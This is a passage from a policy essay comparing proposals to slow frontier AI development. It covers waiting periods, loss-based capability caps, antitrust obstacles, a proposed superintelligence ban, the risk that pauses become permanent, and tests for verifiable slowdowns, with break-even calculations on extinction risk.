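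By these estimates, the proposed wait would not gain the year or two Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months after every model. The real figure would probably be higher, because in Gould and Bostock's results each extra day of waiting gains less than the one before (own calculation). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

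At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The table compares these measures using the number of people who die each day.

| Measure | Delay to advanced AI | Lives lost if AI would end all deaths | Break-even cut in extinction risk | Break-even cut if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, by Lifland's estimate | 2–3 days | 0.3–0.5 million | 0.005 points | 0.0005 points |
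| 14-day wait | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points | 0.008 points |
| Six-week training delay, at face value | 42 days | 7 million | 0.09 points | 0.009 points |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 21 million | 0.27 points | 0.03 points |
| Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 points | 0.8 points |

*Own calculation, with a population of 8 billion and 170,000 deaths a day. The delays for the waiting periods are Gould and Bostock's. The 2030 date in the last row is an assumption.*

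Someone who puts the risk at 5% could not justify the ten-year delay if AI would end all deaths, because the delay would have to remove more risk than there is. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the same person should accept the delay provided it removed at least a sixth of the risk.

A waiting period could fail if staff used the new model for research and called it testing, which computer logs would reveal. It could also fail less visibly if the new model sat unused while everyone used the old one to work on the new model's successor. A lack of new safety findings from those weeks would suggest this had happened.

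### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's leaders want to limit what AI can do instead of when companies may use it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The measure they have in mind comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

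Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower for better models. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. These figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1 (own calculation). Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

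Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees serious drawbacks in a limit based on loss alone. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, The Rupture Brief reports, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warns that if companies are barred from improving pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

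Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A two-year cap would then delay AI by about one year, costing roughly $18,000 per American under Cowen's forecast. To justify that cost, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.18 percentage points (own calculation).

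This cost is an upper estimate, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict. If the cap failed, the models' loss would stay flat while their scores on capability tests kept rising. A limit on several measures would be harder to evade, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements.

Comparing companies is also difficult because each measures the loss on its own private code, so equal losses at OpenAI and Anthropic don't mean equally capable models. An outside evaluator could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's reply mentions such an outside check but the two OpenAI essays don't.

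### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit their output, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

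Pachocki's version may carry less legal risk because each company would adopt the limits separately. But a company that has promised nothing to its rivals can abandon them whenever it likes. A law would avoid both problems because it would bind every company, and the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

Until such a law exists, the benefits of a narrow waiver would outweigh the legal risk, provided it covers only training limits and safety evidence. A broad waiver could let companies use safety as an excuse to fix prices or keep out new competitors. Critics of the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, already suspect this. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists "regulatory capture" among their complaints, along with naivety about China and the objection that the companies could stop by themselves.

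### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter measure in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

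The ban's cost depends on how broadly courts read the list of traits. If the list covered only systems far beyond today's, businesses could still profit from existing AI, and Americans might keep much of the growth that Cowen expects. If Reason is right that it includes current systems, Americans could lose nearly all of that growth. Over thirty years, that loss would be about $306,000 per person, and to justify it the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points (own calculation). For someone who expects growth of 10% a year, Jones's break-even risk of 4.9% is a better guide, and it rises to 29% if AI would also halve mortality.

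Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% could therefore support even the broad ban, if they expected little growth and thought it would remove most of the risk. An American law could hardly do that alone, since it would not stop developers in other countries. Signs of failure would include researchers and data centres moving abroad, or foreign models overtaking American ones. Reason reports that Casar said in November that his priorities included a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This would sacrifice less growth, but it would be hard to define because, as Amodei points out, companies have long used AI for routine parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter training data.

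### The case against slowing down

According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by September, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had not. Opponents of a slowdown have a better argument than Andreessen's comparison of delay to murder. Amodei concedes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI. An accelerationist can say the same of 2026 and, like Bostrom, recommend hurrying towards better models because researchers can learn more about safety from them. A contributor to Improve the News similarly argues that people need hands-on experience to develop defences against misuse.

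The growth economists can also argue that there may be no length of delay worth choosing. Short delays sacrifice little growth but hardly change when advanced AI arrives, while delays long enough to matter sacrifice a lot of growth and give rivals more time to catch up.

The argument about learning is a strong objection to stopping all frontier research now, as Lifland wants. It is a much weaker objection to a waiting period, because the company has already built the better model and its staff can study it during the wait. The dilemma is also weaker than it looks, because a short delay gains little time but also does little harm. If each week of safety work removes enough risk to justify a week's delay, a delay of several weeks is justified too, until the work becomes less productive or a rival takes the lead.

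The opponents are right that nobody has measured what a week of safety work achieves. But that is also a reason to be less confident that going faster is safe.

### Pauses that become permanent

Bostrom fears that a pause could last forever. For someone who expects AI to end ageing, a 1% chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent means an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than the 62 million who die during the year itself. Under Cowen's forecast, which includes no such medical gains, a 1% chance of losing AI for thirty years would raise the cost of the pause by only about 16% (own calculation).

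Grace replies that a permanent pause is unlikely and that regulating AI too little would do far more harm. On Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent pause is almost as bad as extinction for people now alive. Grace is right, then, if lax rules raise the chance of extinction by more than strict rules raise the chance of a permanent pause. That seems likely for a temporary pause, given estimates of extinction risk of 5% or more.

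There is precedent for both short and long pauses. Parekh notes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market and let them return after twenty days. But the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than fifty years. AI has far richer supporters than supersonic flight ever had, and armies want it too. An American government will also be under pressure to end any pause as long as rival countries keep building AI. A worldwide pause is the most likely to reduce the risk, but it is also the most likely to last too long, because it would remove much of the pressure from rivals.

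### What a sound measure needs

A former OpenAI employee, Steven Adler, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies should use the time for serious preventive controls. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic itself wants a credible way for companies to show that they have slowed. A policymaker can turn these demands into four tests:

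- *A trigger.* The rule should state in advance what starts the slowdown, such as a score on a capability test. Waiting periods pass because they begin whenever a company finishes a significantly better model, though someone has to define "significantly". A company that slows down when its leaders feel uneasy gives rivals and regulators nothing to plan around.
- *An end condition.* A date alone lets companies sit out the delay without improving anything, while a demand for proof of safety could keep a pause going forever. A better rule would end the pause on a fixed date unless an independent body finds that the system has failed a published test, and would require a new vote in the legislature to extend it more than once.
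- *A stated use of the time.* Anthropic does well here because it has named security and alignment as the purpose and is moving staff to safety work. A ban that pays for no research would delay the danger without reducing it, except so far as other people do the work.
- *A check on results.* Nobody can observe a fall of 0.09 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so the measure needs a goal that people can observe. Before the six-week delay, for example, Anthropic could have hired a team to try to steal a model, and then had the same team try again in January. If the second attempt succeeded as easily as the first, the delay would have failed at one of its two stated aims.
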